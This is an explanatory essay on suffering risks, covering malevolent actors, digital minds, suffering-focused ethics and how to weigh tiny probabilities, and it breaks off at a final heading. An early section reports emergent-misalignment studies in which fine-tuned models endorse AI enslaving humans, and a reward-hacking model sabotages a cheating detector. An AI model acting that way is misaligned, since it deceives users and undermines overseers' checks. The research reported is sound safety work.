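Some people will hurt others for no practical gain. Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, let students choose between several unpleasant jobs, one of which was putting live bugs into a modified coffee grinder that appeared to kill them but left them unharmed. Students who scored highly on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose this job. In another experiment, such students were willing to do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise.

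It is harder to study whether people like this reach high office. *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, 2020) argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had strongly malevolent personalities, and that ruthlessness may help such people win power. *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, 2020) compared experts' ratings of 14 autocratic leaders with ratings of more than 140 other politicians. The autocrats scored higher for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the experts already knew how these leaders had behaved, and someone who has watched a president jail his critics is likely to rate him as callous. Most dictators have also used cruelty to stay in power, and that motive gives them little reason to torment beings that cannot threaten them.

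Lake reported that within weeks of the publication of *The Pain Axis*, someone had used its code to build what they called an "AI torture chamber". Probably nothing suffered in it, but it suggests that at least a few people would try to hurt digital minds if they existed and anyone could download one.

An AI might also cause the harm itself. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. They called this effect "emergent misalignment".

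In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but in each example the user had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no malicious answers, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention to deceive the user seems to have mattered. An extended version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, included a newer model, GPT-4.1, that answered maliciously about half the time.

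Other teams have found the effect with different training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When they asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared.

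These experiments are good evidence that developers can make a model malicious by accident. If they can, agential s-risks would not require a sadistic human. But the models may only be imitating villains from their training data, and the experiments can't show that such a model would gain much power. The Anthropic study suggests that simple precautions may help.

### Whether anyone would stop it

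80,000 Hours mentioned factory farming and slavery as precedents for suffering on a vast scale. One way to test the comparison is to ask what kept these practices going and whether the same causes would apply to digital minds.

| | Factory farming | Atlantic slavery | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone profit? | Yes, crowded sheds make meat cheaper | Yes, from unpaid labour | Probably from their work, but perhaps not from their pain |
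| Can the victims object? | Not in words | Yes, and many rebelled | Perhaps, unless developers train them not to |
| Do most people accept that they can suffer? | Yes | Yes, though slaveholders played it down | Opinion is divided |
| Has anyone stopped it? | Only some practices, such as barren battery cages in the EU from 2012 | Yes, by law, after a long struggle | Not applicable yet |

Factory farming is the better precedent for neglect. Most people accept that chickens can suffer, dislike seeing it, and buy cheap chicken anyway. The same could easily happen with computers that suffer, since many more people would deny their pain. The comparison is weaker on profit, because a farmer can't buy a chicken that feels nothing, whereas a software company might be able to remove pain from its product, and would have a reason to if suffering made the product work badly.

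The abolition of slavery shows that a profitable and widely accepted cruelty can end. But 81 years passed between Britain's ban on the slave trade in 1807 and abolition in Brazil, the last country in the Americas to end slavery. Enslaved people hastened the end by escaping, testifying and, in Haiti, winning a revolution. Digital minds might speak up too. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median probability that at least 10,000 of them would consistently claim to have good or bad experiences was 88%, though some participants pointed out that companies would have strong incentives to train them not to make such claims. If digital minds numbered in the trillions, even a much faster campaign than the one against slavery could come too late to prevent an s-risk.

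As handpicked examples, the two precedents show only that decent people don't always put a stop to mass suffering.

Dreksler and colleagues found that 85% of the American public and 68% of AI researchers wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place immediately, though the question did not specify which risks the safeguards were for. In the same survey, support for protecting the welfare of AI systems with experiences was far lower than for protecting animals, and closer to the level for protecting businesses. Caviola and Saad's participants expected that ten years after the first digital mind is created, about half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds. They also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds can be helped or harmed.

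Fernandez and colleagues thought the worst future would be one in which AI is conscious and society wrongly believes it isn't. They blamed the present neglect of the subject on uncertainty, politicians' and the public's limited knowledge of it, and competition from more urgent problems. They recommended against deliberately trying to build a conscious AI. Someone could still build one by accident, and Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed sharply about how many digital minds people would create intentionally.

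Anthropic has gone further than most companies. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the company interviewed its model Claude Opus 3 when retiring it in January 2026, and gave it a blog after it said it wanted somewhere to share its thoughts. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, considers research on AI welfare unnecessary and dangerous. He worries that telling models they may have rights will make them harder to control. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants to avoid the problem by building AI that could not be conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* outlines three ways he might do this and finds serious obstacles to each. One way is to remove the parts of a model that resemble human consciousness, but the model seems to need some of those parts to reason.

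So at least some people would try to stop digital minds from suffering. But a blog for a retired chatbot cost Anthropic very little, and it is no evidence of what a company would do if preventing suffering meant giving up half its revenue.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a proponent and a sceptic each give a probability to the four claims. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Proponent | Sceptic | Proponent's figure divided by sceptic's |
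|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| They exist in vast numbers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Many suffer severely | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Nobody stops it | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| All four | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 500 |

The proponent arrives at a probability of one in 200 and the sceptic at one in 100,000. Their estimates for any single claim differ by at most a factor of ten, but these differences multiply, so their final estimates differ by a factor of 500. Both can be reasonable, because the evidence for each claim is too weak to rule out either estimate.

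Such calculations can mislead when they ignore how the claims are connected. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is the probability of a claim given that all the earlier claims are true. The sceptic's last figure should therefore be the probability that nobody stops the suffering *in a world where it is already happening on a vast scale*, but it is easy to estimate a different probability by mistake.

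Imagine that one future in ten is callous. In the callous futures, there is a 10% chance of severe mass suffering, and a 91% chance that nobody would stop mistreatment of digital minds. In the other nine futures, mass suffering never happens, and people would fail to stop lesser mistreatment only 1% of the time. Averaged over all ten futures, the probability of mass suffering is 1% and the probability that nobody intervenes is 10%, which are exactly the sceptic's figures. But mass suffering occurs only in the callous futures, where hardly anyone intervenes. The correct figure for the last claim is therefore 0.91, and the total becomes

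0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.000091,

about nine times the sceptic's original answer.

Connections between the steps can also make an s-risk less likely. If people also learned how to detect and remove pain from the science needed to build billions of digital minds, a world with that many digital minds would have less suffering to stop. Shiller and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with their indicators of consciousness, many of which have a common cause. They compared counting such indicators separately to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and checks it by buying another copy of the same newspaper.

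Calculations of this kind also mislead by leaving out other routes to s-risks. The four claims above concern digital minds, so the total omits wild animals on other planets and anything nobody has thought of. Suppose the animals add a separate probability of 0.0002. The proponent's total rises only from 0.005 to 0.0052, but the sceptic's rises from 0.00001 to 0.00021, which is 21 times as much. Assigning a tiny probability to one scenario therefore doesn't show that s-risks as a whole are that unlikely. However, a proponent shouldn't inflate the total with imaginary routes, because each route needs its own evidence.

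### Published estimates

The published judgments about s-risks as a whole are mostly rankings in words rather than numerical estimates. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, even though its author wants more people to work on them. The staff of 80,000 Hours made a similar but very tentative guess. They suggested that the risk may be low because most agents seek happiness and avoid suffering, and because people may have strong incentives to prevent such disasters. But they added that a flourishing future may need many things to go right, such as justice and beauty as well as happiness, while terrible suffering may need only a few things to go wrong.

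"Much less likely than extinction" covers a wide range of probabilities. Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Both the proponent's one in 200 and the sceptic's one in 100,000 would be much less likely than that.

Hussein Abbass objected in Prothom Alo to putting percentages on the chance of extinction from AI. His objection applies at least as strongly to s-risks, because there are no past cases to count and no tested model to calculate from. Caviola and Saad partly agreed, since they placed more weight on their participants' reasons than on the numbers. A defender of numbers can reply that "very unlikely" is also a guess, and is harder to dispute. The invented figures above at least show that the two people disagree most over whether many digital minds would suffer severely. The best experiments on that claim so far have found a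 signal in language models that may have nothing to do with feeling.

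## How much depends on giving suffering special weight

Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 essay that set out the case for studying s-risks, has said that he and his early colleagues gave preventing suffering special weight. They took up s-risks because such events could in theory dwarf every nearer source of suffering, not because the risks seemed especially likely or easy to reduce. They started with a kind of event that would be terrible by their own standards and then asked whether it could happen, whereas charitable research usually starts with a known problem, such as malaria, and looks for a remedy.

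A critic might therefore suspect that s-risk research is a moral commitment presented as a finding.

### Motives and answers

People's reasons for asking a question are different from their grounds for answering it. A woman may spend her career testing wall panels because her brother died in a house fire, but her grief doesn't change the temperature at which a panel catches fire.

S-risk researchers can't check their answers by experiment, so their hopes and fears can affect those answers more easily. Gloor acknowledged two ways this could happen. People who search for reasons why a disaster might occur tend to find some and become too confident in them. And people who select the worst of many scenarios tend to select those they have overestimated. Suppose a hundred scenarios each have a true probability of 0.1%, and a researcher's estimates are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction.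 The scenario with the highest estimate will probably look nearly 1% likely, although it is no more likely than the rest.

Some s-risk researchers have published conclusions that make s-risks look less pressing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's own guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, and Baumann played down natural s-risks. They would have little reason to write either if they were only presenting their values as research.

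The suspicion is more justified about the definition. Gloor said he and his colleagues added the second yardstick, expected future suffering, partly because a galaxy-wide utopia seemed to count as an s-risk under the first if people there sometimes had headaches. He noted that the addition ensures s-risks are always a top priority for people who focus on suffering and the long-term future, provided anyone can reduce them. For those people, "s-risks are a top priority" is therefore nearly true by definition, and nobody should present it as a discovery. Whether any real danger fits the definition is still a factual question.

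### Strict and mild versions

Suffering-focused views range from strict to mild. Magnus Vinding defended a fairly strict one in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). The strictest are forms of negative utilitarianism, under which the right action is roughly the one that leads to the least suffering. Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight and aim to maximise happiness minus suffering.

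The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguished four versions of the negative view, which vary in strength. The table adds the classical view for comparison.

| View | Rule | Can enough happiness outweigh a pinprick? | Can it outweigh a lifetime of torture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | No | No |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but never enough to outweigh any suffering | No | No |
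| Lexical threshold | Some suffering is too bad for any happiness to outweigh | Yes | No, if it is past the threshold |
| Weak | Both count, but suffering counts more | Yes | Yes, but it takes extra happiness |
| Classical | Both count equally | Yes | Yes |

Many suffering-focused views are not utilitarian. Jamie Mayerfeld, whose work Vinding draws on, thinks that no amount of bliss can justify allowing one being's lifelong torture, but he also believes in respecting people's autonomy. A milder and more popular asymmetry applies only to creating new lives. On this view, we have a strong reason not to create miserable people but no strong reason to create happy ones. Knutsson and Vinding add in their introduction to the subject that the main concern of suffering-focused views is usually severe suffering, not discomfort.

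### The case for special weight

Vinding began with choices that make one person happy at another's expense. In one example, two children must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off. One would love the ride, the other would find it very unpleasant, and both are perfectly content to stay off. Most people would keep them off. Vinding thought that keeping them off is arguably still the common-sense choice even if many more children would enjoy the ride.

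That last step is doubtful. Towns hold firework displays although the noise terrifies some dogs and some war veterans, and few people think the displays are obviously wrong. Vinding, who devotes a chapter to biases that make people underrate suffering, could answer that a custom's popularity is weak evidence that it is acceptable.

Vinding's main argument is that our first priority should be to minimise suffering so extreme that the person enduring it finds it unbearable and judges, at that moment, that nothing could ever outweigh it. We normally decide whether a pleasure is worth some pain by asking the person who has both. That doesn't work here, because we can also imagine someone so ecstatic that she judges her joy to outweigh any agony. The two can't both be right, so Vinding proposed siding with whoever is worst off.

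A classical utilitarian will object that siding with the sufferer already gives suffering special weight, so the argument assumes much of what it sets out to prove. It's also unclear why a judgment made in agony should have so much authority, since pain can make it hard to think about anything else. Vinding replied that some people still hold the same view after the pain has stopped, and that states of joy as extreme as the worst agony may not exist. His argument makes the view easier to sympathise with, but it won't convince someone who trusts calm reflection more than judgments made in agony.

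### The case against it

Ord objects that the absolute view gives no weight to happiness. He imagines a utopia without suffering, whose inhabitants might lose nearly all their joy and be left with piped music and potatoes. If the change caused no suffering, an absolute negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent it. The lexical view is hardly better, because it would require imposing this dull existence on everyone to save one of them from pricking a thumb on a rose.

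Threshold views avoid both examples, so Ord offered a different argument against them. Imagine a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. Each should be only a limited number of times worse than the next. With a thousand steps, and each pain twice as bad as the next one down, agony would be

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

times as bad as the pinprick. That is an enormous number, but it is finite. If some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, and the value of happiness can grow without limit, then enough happiness can outweigh agony. To avoid this, a supporter of a threshold has to say that two almost identical pains differ immensely in importance, or that happiness eventually stops adding value.

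In a reply to the essay, Knutsson (2016) argued that a threshold need not be sharp, just as some men are bald and others aren't, though no single hair makes the difference. He also thought a supporter could accept a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all possible happiness were worth at most a million units, it could outweigh suffering that counted for 500,000 but never suffering that counted for two million. These replies make the view consistent. But with a ceiling, once one galaxy is happy enough, a second happy galaxy adds almost nothing, which many people will find as strange as what Ord described.

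Ord thought the weak view was incoherent unless somebody could say what makes an amount of suffering equal to an amount of happiness. In a short video, Benthamite suggests imagining the happiest and the most miserable brains that could be built from the same number of elementary particles, and counting the happiness of one and the suffering of the other as one unit each. Nobody can carry out this measurement, but Knutsson pointed out that classical utilitarians need a common scale just as much.

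Ord's main objection applies to every version of the view that suffering deserves special weight. People accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wanted to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. If suffering counted three times as much as happiness, the trade would have a value of 10 − 15 = −5 and would be forbidden, although everybody would be better off. Knutsson doubted that such cases involve much real suffering, and noted that exercise and hard work often prevent worse suffering later. He thought a fairer example was a person who lets a medical company make him ill for a day so that he can buy champagne instead of sparkling wine, and he didn't find it absurd to call that unwise.

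He also noted that suffering might be worse *for the person* than the same amount of happiness is good, and not only morally worse. In that case, the bargain would not have been in everyone's interest. But if the people involved still insist that it was, the theorist has to tell them they are wrong about their own interests, as defenders of most other forms of utilitarianism sometimes must.

Ord's objections are strong against the absolute and lexical views but weaker against the milder ones. He found it reasonable to count happiness and suffering equally while believing that relieving suffering often does more good. The dispute is about the value of outcomes, so his arguments give no reason to think s-risks are less likely.

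### Which claims need special weight

| Claim | Does it need special weight on suffering? |
|---|---|
| An s-risk could happen | No, this is a question of fact |
| It would be very bad if it did | No, nearly every moral view agrees |
| A few people should study how to prevent it | No, if the research has some chance of helping |
| Preventing s-risks should come before preventing extinction | Usually, unless s-risks are fairly likely or easy to reduce |
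| Nobody should create a galaxy with one tortured being for every hundred million happy ones | Yes, and probably a great deal |

The last row is based on a question Vinding asked about a population of 10³². If 99.999999% were extremely happy, the other 10²⁴ would be in extreme suffering. A classical utilitarian would want to prevent that suffering but could still welcome the galaxy as a whole.

Gloor gave a reason for caution that doesn't require giving suffering special weight. Just as parents who want many children should take reasonable precautions so that none of them ends up predictably miserable, people who want a vast and happy future should take some care not to create a terrible one by accident. Jon Leighton and David Veldran argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) that an AI that faithfully followed society's present values could make society's moral blind spots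 permanent. Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally could accept both arguments.

### An example with two exchange rates

Suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects, described here with invented numbers. The first lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. If humanity survives, the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The second lowers the probability of an s-risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The s-risk would add 400 units of suffering to the future and change nothing else.

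The exchange rate is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The table gives the expected value of each project at two rates.

| Project | One to one | Five to one |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.01 × (100 − 10) = 0.9 | 0.01 × (100 − 50) = 0.5 |
| Prevent the s-risk | 0.001 × 400 = 0.4 | 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 |

If suffering is weighted at one to one, preventing extinction is more than twice as valuable as preventing the s-risk. At two to one, both projects are worth 0.8, and at five to one, preventing the s-risk is four times as valuable as preventing extinction. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about which project to fund if they weight suffering differently.

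Different factual estimates can also reverse the ranking. If the second project lowered the probability of the s-risk by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would be worth 1.2 at an exchange rate of one to one, and a classical utilitarian should choose it. If it lowered the probability by only 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth 0.2 at five to one, and even the donor who gives suffering extra weight should prefer to prevent extinction. The proponent and the sceptic imagined earlier differed by a factor of 500 over the probability of an s-risk, which could easily matter more than a fivefold difference in values. On a threshold view, however, the worst suffering has no exchange rate, and the donor may choose the s-risk project however small its effect.

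### Whether the ethics is dangerous

At ten to one, the future in the example is worth 100 − 100 = 0, so saving humanity has no net value, and at higher rates it makes things worse. The philosopher R. N. Smart, who coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in 1958, raised a more dramatic version of this objection. He argued that if suffering is all that matters, it seems right to destroy the world painlessly, or even violently if that causes less suffering than letting life continue.

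Vinding conceded that, on his view, it would be right in a hypothetical case to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life, if the only alternative were to let it continue with the extreme suffering it contains. He thought a button that removed only the extreme suffering might be better still. But he argued that nobody should try to end all sentient life in reality, because an attempt would probably fail and leave a more violent, less cooperative world with more suffering. If humans did die out, he argued, another species or civilisation might take their place and treat its victims worse. He added that nearly everyone can support preventing the worst futures, whereas a threat to humanity would turn potential allies into enemies.

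Defenders also point out that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it seems to approve of painlessly killing everyone if happier beings would replace them. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who argues against negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a related accusation against utilitarians at AI companies. He feared that they would risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs, though he allowed that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. His target was the pursuit of the greatest total well-being, which isn't a suffering-focused goal, so the essay isn't evidence against s-risk research. It does suggest that valuing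 happiness highly can also make people reckless about extinction.

The problem remains even if other views share it. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness is probably more likely to decline to help prevent extinction, or to quietly oppose efforts to prevent it, than to try to cause it. But people can study a philosophy without accepting it. Qureshi and Wiblin summarise an interview in which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examined arguments in favour of extinction, including negative utilitarianism, and still concluded that extinction would be very bad.

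The main writers on s-risks say they are committed to cooperation. Tomasik, for example, recommended a compromise over space colonisation. To explain the benefits, Vinding gave the example of a Republican and a Democrat who each plan to give $1,000 to their own party. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so both donors may do better by giving the $2,000 to a charity they both like. He also argued for treating honesty and non-violence as firm rules, because people who allow themselves exceptions whenever their calculations seem to favour one tend to find exceptions that suit them.

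This is sensible advice, and it counts against the view that s-risk researchers are fanatics. But most of Vinding's reasons are about consequences, so they might no longer persuade someone who became convinced that destroying the world would work. Mayerfeld has a more secure safeguard because he considers it wrong in itself to seek to destroy sentient life, even painlessly.

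## How to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous harm

The comparison between preventing extinction and preventing an s-risk used expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Insurers set their prices in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a general version of this method is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but outcomes of infinite or unbounded value are among the main challenges to it. The method becomes hard to trust when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Critics suspect that s-risk research is worth funding only if we trust the method in those cases.

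### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it sensible to believe in God. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is too large to write out in full, even with all the atoms in the universe, but a few symbols can specify it. He is almost certainly lying. But adding one more symbol makes the number vastly larger while making his story only slightly more complicated and so, on a standard way of assigning probabilities, only slightly less probable. Anyone who multiplies the number of deaths by their probability therefore has to hand over the money. Yudkowsky would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than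 pay, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a larger repayment tomorrow. Pascal sees perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the man would return with ten times what is in the wallet. When the mugger offers 2,000 times as much, Pascal answers that this is far less likely, since the man probably doesn't have that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and promises Pascal 10¹⁸ extra happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10¹⁶, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

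An s-risk researcher can look uncomfortably like Pascal's mugger, because she asks for a modest sum now, describes an immense horror, and can't show that it is likely. But the mugger's word is the only evidence for his powers, and he picks whatever number makes paying him seem worthwhile. Other people can check the researcher's claims that software is easy to copy and that people tolerate factory farming.

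That difference may not be enough. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a new dialogue in which a man in a pub wants a free pint. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how an everyday action might affect it, without appealing to magic.

### The s-risk version in numbers

The proponent's estimates for the four steps of the argument multiplied out to 0.005, and the sceptic's to 0.00001. Suppose that an s-risk would involve 10¹⁵ lives of severe suffering, and that some action would remove one millionth of whatever risk there is. All these numbers are invented.

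| | Chance of the s-risk | Chance that the action prevents it | Expected gain if 10¹⁵ lives are at stake | Expected gain if 10²⁰ lives are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 0.005 | 5 in a billion | 5 million lives | 500 billion lives |
| Sceptic | 0.00001 | 1 in 100 billion | 10,000 lives | 1 billion lives |

The alternative is a programme that is certain to spare 10,000 people a life of severe suffering. With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, the proponent should think the action 500 times better than the programme, and the sceptic should consider the two equally good, so their disagreement about the evidence matters a great deal.

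With 10²⁰ lives at stake, the sceptic should now think the action 100,000 times better than the programme, and would have to lower the probability of the s-risk to one in ten billion to become indifferent between them again. A writer can get from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ by assuming that the victims occupy 100,000 star systems instead of one. If a proponent answers every doubt about the probability by assuming more victims, the comparison with the mugger is fair.

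### Why every answer has a price

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has an unpleasant implication. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Each trade looks good, but she dies shortly after making 50,000 of them, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

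Beckstead and Thomas also defined a negative version of the problem, for suffering. A 99.9% chance of ten years of misery seems worse than one year for certain, a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years seems worse still, and so on. If every step makes things worse, a person should accept the certain year to escape a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long ordeal. Beckstead and Thomas called this conclusion reckless. Someone who rejects it must either be "timid", holding that at some point even a slight drop in probability makes up for any increase in suffering, or deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C.

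### Accepting the long odds

In *In defence of fanaticism*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the view that a chance of a good outcome, however tiny, can outweigh any certain good if the outcome is large enough. Decision theorists call this view fanaticism. It applies to the s-risk example because sparing people from suffering counts as a gain. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic kind of computer, with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He agrees that choosing the research seems wrong, but argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems.

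Part of his defence is that we have poor intuitions about small probabilities. He cited an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another he cited, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns events we cannot affect. Suppose a woman prefers a modest certain gain to a long shot, however large the prize. She judges her options by the total value of all history, and she is very unsure how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson showed that certain kinds of extreme uncertainty about the past can give the long shot at least as good a chance as the certain gain of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. She should then choose the long shot.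 Yet she knows that she would go back to preferring the certain gain if archaeologists told her the true value of Indus Valley life, whatever it was. Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have disputed this style of argument, and Wilkinson defended it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

The argument makes it harder to dismiss fanatics as confused. But relying on fanaticism creates a problem for s-risk researchers. Beckstead and Thomas showed that a reckless person must rank even the tiniest chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. By the same reasoning, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that an infinite hell is real would matter more than 10²⁰ lives of suffering, and the donor should give her money to missionaries.

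The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a middle position. According to a forum summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks people who dislike fanaticism should prefer "permissivism", the view that it is reasonable to rank some long shots either above or below guaranteed gains. A donor could then reasonably choose either the s-risk action or the programme with a guaranteed benefit, but neither she nor her critics could claim that the other choice was unreasonable.

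### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019) argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

Monton's reason is that we only live once. A casino can rely on averages because it plays thousands of times, but a person who keeps taking long shots will probably die before one succeeds. Wilkinson replied that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, so their long shots can average out even if one person's do not. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* similarly argued that if we think of each decision as part of a long series, all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximise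 expected value every time.

These replies only partly reassure s-risk donors, because their donations all address the same possible future. Even if a million donors each removed a millionth of the risk, and so together removed all of it, by the sceptic's estimate there would still be a 99.999% chance that there had been nothing to prevent. To get a reliable average result, they would need to spread their money over many unrelated long shots.

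A threshold of one in a billion is far more permissive than Buffon's, but it still matters which probability one compares with it.

| | Proponent | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chance of the s-risk above one in a billion? | Yes, 0.005 | Yes, 0.00001 |
| Is the chance that the action prevents it above one in a billion? | Yes, 5 in a billion | No, 1 in 100 billion |

A sceptic can therefore ignore the action only by counting the chance that it makes a difference rather than the chance of the event. Kosonen (2023) argued in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. One of her reasons is that groups meet disaster when each member counts only their own chance of making a difference. For example, many defence stations might together be likely to stop an approaching asteroid, though each is very unlikely to stop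 it alone. If every crew ignores its own small chance, none of them will fire.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that a seatbelt is very unlikely to save a person's life on any particular trip, but always wearing one is a sensible policy. A funder could likewise consider a fifty-year research programme instead of a single grant. That seems reasonable if the programme will actually happen, but someone can get almost any small probability over a threshold by imagining enough helpers.

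Applying the threshold to the probability of the event has the opposite fault, because it rules out almost nothing. Once the s-risk is above the threshold, any effect on it counts, even one part in a trillion trillion, and large enough stakes can make that effect look important.

The result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the sceptic splits the s-risk into 20,000 equally likely scenarios, according to who causes it and when, each has a probability of one in two billion. She could then ignore every scenario, and therefore ignore the whole risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, listed this among the problems with ignoring small probabilities. Another is that people who follow this rule would not care whether a risk below the threshold involved 10¹⁵ victims or 10²⁰, or whether somebody made it a thousand times smaller. Beckstead and Thomas suggested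 repairing the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. This solves the problem of dividing up the possibilities, but near the threshold a tiny change in probability still matters more than any number of victims.

In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) examined the further difficulty that someone who ignores small probabilities may accept a series of trades that leaves him worse off. Suppose a man ignores probabilities below one in a billion and owns a ticket for a trillion-pound lottery prize. He wins only if a coin lands heads and a machine then draws his number. His overall chance is 0.8 in a billion, so he treats the ticket as worthless and sells it for a penny. If the coin lands heads, his chance rises to 1.6 in a billion, and he pays £1,000 to buy the ticket back, even though he could have foreseen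 this when he sold it.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes ignoring small objective chances, such as those in a fair lottery, from ignoring small probabilities that express our uncertainty about what the world is like. The sceptic's one in 100 billion is the second kind. It comes from multiplying guesses, and if those guesses are slightly too high, the true figure may be zero. But the guesses may also be too low, so this uncertainty can hardly justify rounding down every time.

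### Putting a limit on badness

Another way to stop the mugger is to deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose no catastrophe can be worse than 10¹² lives of severe suffering, however many victims it has. The proponent's action is then worth 5,000 lives and the sceptic's 10, so both should choose the programme that spares 10,000, even if the stake is raised to 10²⁰.

A limit on how much happiness can count is strange, but a limit on suffering seems harsher. If a trillion victims reach the limit, the next trillion count for nothing. Beckstead and Thomas saw little reason to accept that additional suffering matters less when there is already a lot of it. In one of their examples, someone must choose between two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. On heads, 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year under the first option and 10⁸⁰ under the second. On tails, one person has one enjoyable day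 under the first option and two under the second. Someone who thinks the suffering of 10¹⁰ people is already close to the limit should choose the second option for the sake of the extra enjoyable day.

The limit also makes distant events relevant. If beings in another galaxy have already suffered enough to bring the universe close to the limit, torture on Earth would hardly matter. Applying the limit to each event separately would avoid this, but it requires deciding where one event ends and the next begins.

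Kosonen's thesis points out that theories with a limit on badness can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose the limit is 1,000 sufferers and there are 2,000 people. Under one plan, a coin toss decides whether all of them suffer or none do. Under another, a lottery picks 900 of them to suffer. The first plan has an expected badness of 500, because 2,000 victims count as only 1,000, while the second has 900. Someone who accepts the limit should prefer the coin toss, although it gives everyone a 50% chance of suffering instead of 45%.

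### Lowering the probability as the stakes rise

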